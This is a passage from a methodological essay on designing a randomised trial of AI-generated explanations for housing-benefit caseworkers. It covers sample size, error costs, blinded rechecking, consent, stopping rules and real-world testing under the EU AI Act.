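Wrongful refusals are rarer and need a larger trial. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 decisions per group before clustering. Correlations are often lower for rare outcomes. At a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, so the trial would need 215 caseworkers per group. At 0.05, it would need 642 per group, more than the agency employs. The agency can estimate the correlation during the silent run by rechecking old decisions. If it is 0.01, 240 caseworkers per group would be enough for both outcomes, even if 10% of them left.

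For the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.5 for about 90 patients per officer, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006. They set a target of 9,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Deaths and hospital admissions were much rarer than treatment failures, and simulations run after the first results suggested that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

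### Why people stay in the group they were assigned to

The analysis should include caseworkers who never open an explanation, because they may differ from those who do. Suppose half of caseworkers are careful and get 7% of claims wrong, while the other half are hurried and get 13% wrong. If the explanation has no effect and only the careful caseworkers open it, those who opened it will have an error rate of 7%, compared with 10% in the control group. The agency would then wrongly credit the explanation with a 3-point reduction in errors.

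Randomisation makes the two complete groups comparable, so the main analysis keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to (an intention-to-treat analysis). This analysis also estimates the effect of providing explanations, which is the practical question because the agency can provide them but can't make people read them.

This makes an effect harder to detect when few people open the explanation. If only 45% do, as in the lending experiment, a 2-point fall in errors among them becomes 0.9 points across the group, and detecting it would take nearly 1,000 caseworkers per group. The pilot therefore includes a condition on opening rates. If caseworkers open only 45% of explanations, the agency should fix the screen or accept that it can't find out whether the explanations work.

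The agency can also estimate the effect among caseworkers who open explanations by dividing the average effect by the share of caseworkers who open them (0.9/0.45 = 2). This works only if an unopened explanation has no effect. An "Explain" button might reassure some caseworkers who never click it, so this figure belongs in a secondary analysis.

### Counting the right errors

Fewer errors can still be a worse result. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs €3,000 on average, counting the claimant's debts and the price of an appeal, and a wrongful payment costs €500. One possible result would be:

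| Per 1,000 claims | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 20 | 25 |
| Wrongful payments | 80 | 55 |
| All errors | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of errors | €100,000 | €102,500 |

Errors fall from 10% to 8%, exactly the drop the agency planned to detect, but the cost goes up. Explanations would save money if the price of a refusal were below €2,500, so the agency should publish both kinds of error and the total cost under a range of prices. The limit on wrongful refusals is a separate condition because savings elsewhere shouldn't justify more of them.

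Time per claim has to include the senior colleague's time when a caseworker escalates. More escalation isn't always bad, since caseworkers may have noticed real reasons for doubt, but it takes up senior colleagues' time and makes claimants wait longer. The trial should also record whether caseworkers followed each recommendation and whether it was right, which shows how any change in errors came about.

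The agency can track how long claimants waited, whether they appealed and won, and whether they fell behind on their rent or lost their home within a year. It should check whether wrongful refusals increased among disabled claimants or people who need an interpreter. These groups will be too small for firm conclusions unless the effect is large, but a worrying difference is a reason to look at individual cases.

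### Finding out who was right

Appeals are a poor measure of whether decisions were correct. They can take months, people who receive money by mistake rarely complain, and many who were wrongly refused never appeal. If explanations helped caseworkers write more convincing refusal letters, the number of appeals might fall even if the decisions were no better.

The agency has experienced reviewers recheck 100 random decisions from each caseworker. The reviewers don't see the recommendation or the explanation, and don't know which group the caseworker was in. Someone first has to remove any explanation text that caseworkers copied into their notes, because it would reveal the group. A second reviewer repeats a random tenth of the checks to measure how often reviewers disagree.

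At 20 minutes each, 48,000 checks take 16,000 hours. At €40 an hour they cost €640,000, probably more than everything else in the trial combined. When reviewers find that a claimant was wrongly refused, the agency has to record the original decision as an error and then correct it straight away. It follows the same procedure in both groups.

The agency will never learn the truth about some claims, because a landlord doesn't reply or a claimant moves away. Even a few missing results can matter when the outcome is rare. In Kenya, researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. That is a small share of more than 9,000 patients, but there were only 102 and 94 treatment failures. The agency should report how its result would change if errors were unusually common among the missing claims in one group.

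### Recording what people do with an explanation

The software logs which explanation appeared, whether the caseworker opened it, how long it stayed on screen, which documents the caseworker looked at next, and the final decision. It also saves the exact version of the model and the explanation. This log would quickly expose the kind of configuration error that occurred in Kenya.

Before the trial, the designers should write down what each part of the explanation is supposed to make people do. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) created a catalogue for this purpose in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*. They showed nine doctors and five teachers mock screens from AI systems and asked how they would act. The catalogue links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions, from opening a patient's record to phoning a pharmacist. The actions include changes of mind, as when one doctor said, "I think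 I would trust the application more." The screens weren't interactive and the participants had no real cases to decide, so the catalogue is better for choosing which actions to record than for predicting how often they will happen.

In the housing agency, an explanation that cites an expired contract should lead the caseworker to open the contract. If caseworkers open it and still make the same mistakes, the evidence may be unclear. If they never open it, a better explanation may not help, because they aren't checking anything. A log can't record a phone call to the landlord or a loss of confidence in the software, so the agency would also need a short questionnaire about a few randomly chosen claims.

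### Updates, stopping and follow-up

The supplier should freeze the model and the explanation system for the four months of the trial. Agweyu and colleagues used a single release of GPT-4o with fixed settings and instructions. If a security flaw forces an update, both groups should get it on the same day, and the analysis should compare results before and after the update. Even a shared update could change the value of explanations, for example by making the model right more often.

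An independent board watches for harm. In Kenya, such a board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. Investigators had to report every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours of hearing about it. The housing agency's board might pause the trial if early checks showed that the rate of wrongful refusals was a percentage point higher with explanations, or immediately if a software fault caused a series of wrongful refusals.

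Stopping early for a benefit should be much harder. If the board tested the result at the usual 5% level on five occasions as the data accumulated, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 14%. Trials stopped early for a benefit also tend to exaggerate it, because a result is more likely to reach the threshold when random variation has inflated it. One simple rule is to require a *p*-value below 0.001 at every early test and keep the usual threshold for the final one.

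The first month is for training, and the main analysis uses only decisions made after it. The plan has to state this in advance, since the agency could otherwise discard whichever month looked worst. Follow-up lasts a year, because caseworkers may use explanations differently once the novelty wears off. Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that relying on automated reasoning might erode people's skills. To test for this, the agency could have both groups decide 20 recorded claims without AI, once before the trial and again a year later.

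### Consent and placebo explanations

Claimants need the allowance, so they may feel unable to refuse the agency that pays it. Refusing to take part must have no effect on the claim, and the consent form should make this clear. The agency also has to ask for consent before anyone knows which caseworker will get the claim. If people agreed more often when they expected a caseworker with explanations, the groups would not be comparable. In Kenya, researchers obtained consent before the consultation, and 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined.

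Caseworkers are in a similar position because their employer runs the trial. Managers should not see individual error rates from it, because they might hold poor results with the new screen against staff at their next appraisal. The trial also loses data when staff do not consent. The Kenyan trial had to exclude 570 patients because the officers who treated them had not consented.

Placebo explanations are a harder problem because, in live work, a placebo could lead a caseworker to refuse a tenant who gains nothing from the comparison. Telling caseworkers that some explanations are empty would be more honest, but it might make them distrust the explanations under test too.

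The agency can avoid this by using placebos only on recorded claims after the live trial. If it needs a live control for the effect of having something extra on the screen, it could show a third group the three newest documents in the file, labelled as such. That panel is truthful but might be mildly useful, so it isn't a pure placebo. The third group would also need another 240 caseworkers, bringing the total to 720, which is more than the agency has.

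### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed duties for high-risk uses. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) lists access to essential public services and benefits among these uses, so the housing software would probably qualify as high-risk. Working with a university wouldn't exempt the agency, because the software decides real claims and the exception for scientific research covers only systems developed and put into service solely for research (Wernick and Meding, 2025).

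Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions without joining a regulatory sandbox, a controlled testing environment supervised by a regulator. It originally covered the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states set up their own schemes for another group of products, which now includes machinery. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the wider rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

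A test like the circuit-board experiment would often fall outside these rules. The Omnibus clarifies that software does not count as a safety component if it only assists users or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety.

The safeguards are close to what a careful trial would include anyway. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* lists a testing plan for the market surveillance authority, registration in an EU database, a time limit, extra protection for vulnerable people, and oversight by competent staff. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's output. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), the authority can veto a test, or stop it if unaddressed risks emerge.

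Article 61 covers consent, and the Omnibus did not amend it. Its text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World* reproduces, requires freely given consent before a person takes part. They must first learn:

- the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions of the test and how long their part in it will last
- that they can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it
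- how to ask for the AI's recommendation or decision to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's EU identification number and whom to contact.

Consent must be dated, and the person giving it must get a copy. The right to have a decision reversed makes little sense for a caseworker, so the agency should ask for consent from claimants as well as its staff.

Withdrawal complicates the analysis because the agency has to delete the data of anyone who withdraws. If more claimants withdraw from one group than another, the groups may no longer be comparable. The agency can still keep an anonymous count of withdrawals in each group, which would show any imbalance but not correct for it.

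It is less clear whether Article 60 applies to this trial. It covers testing before a system goes on the market or into service, and the agency has used these recommendations for a year. If the version with explanations counts as a new system, the article applies. If it counts as a feature of the old one, the trial changes a system already in use. Adding explanations in 2028 might also bring the high-risk duties forward by two years. Those duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. A system already in service by then comes under them only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The agency should ask for the regulator's view before the pilot and follow the conditions in Articles 60 and 61 whatever the answer, because they protect claimants.

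*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) notes that providers remain liable for damage even when they test in real-world conditions under a regulator's supervision. The written agreement that the Act requires between supplier and agency should therefore specify who compensates a family that loses its home after a faulty explanation, and who has the authority to switch the software off.

### Too slow and too expensive?

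Many developers would object that no AI product stays unchanged for this long. The invented test takes about a year from the silent run to the last office, plus a year of follow-up, and the supplier might release several new models in that time. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a temporal benchmark because newer versions were likely to do better.

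The cost is easier to defend, at least for an organisation of this size. If errors fell by 2 percentage points, the agency would make 18,000 fewer mistakes a year. At the current average of €1,000 per error, that would save €18 million, so €640,000 for rechecking is a modest price for finding out whether errors do fall. A housing charity with 12 advisers can't make the same argument, and could never reach 191 people per group. It would have to join other charities in a shared trial or use results from elsewhere, which carry the uncertainty of the cross-domain interval.

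Much of the expense also goes into a way to assign caseworkers, a log, a consent process and a trained group of reviewers, all of which the agency can use again to test the next explanation. Several designs can share one control group. Comparing two explanations with the recommendation alone takes three groups of 191, or 573 caseworkers, which the agency has. Two separate trials would take 764. The control group has to work during the same months as the others, because last year's caseworkers had a different model and different claims.

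Testing in stages also saves money, because a design that fails the silent run never reaches the trial. After a model update, the agency could repeat the silent run and a test on recorded claims, and run another full trial only if the model's error rate or the form of the explanation had changed beyond a limit set in advance. This is a compromise, because cheap tests have missed effects on people before. A new model that writes more persuasive explanations could pass every cheap test and still mislead caseworkers.

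A much smaller trial is enough where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Suppose the same agency uses AI to send incoming letters to the right department, and a misdirected letter loses a day. The agency might care only about an explanation that halves the error rate, from 10% to 5%. Detecting that takes about 430 independent decisions per group, or 26 people per group with 100 decisions each. Such a trial would be too small to detect a fall from 10% to 8%, but the agency wouldn't need to know about a benefit that small.

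The objection that trials are too slow is harder to answer when a supplier changes its explanations every month. No trial can keep up with that, and a result from March is weak evidence about the version that caseworkers see in September. An agency that wants evidence could use the contract to set a minimum period between major changes. If the supplier refuses, the agency can still buy the recommendations and leave the explanations switched off.
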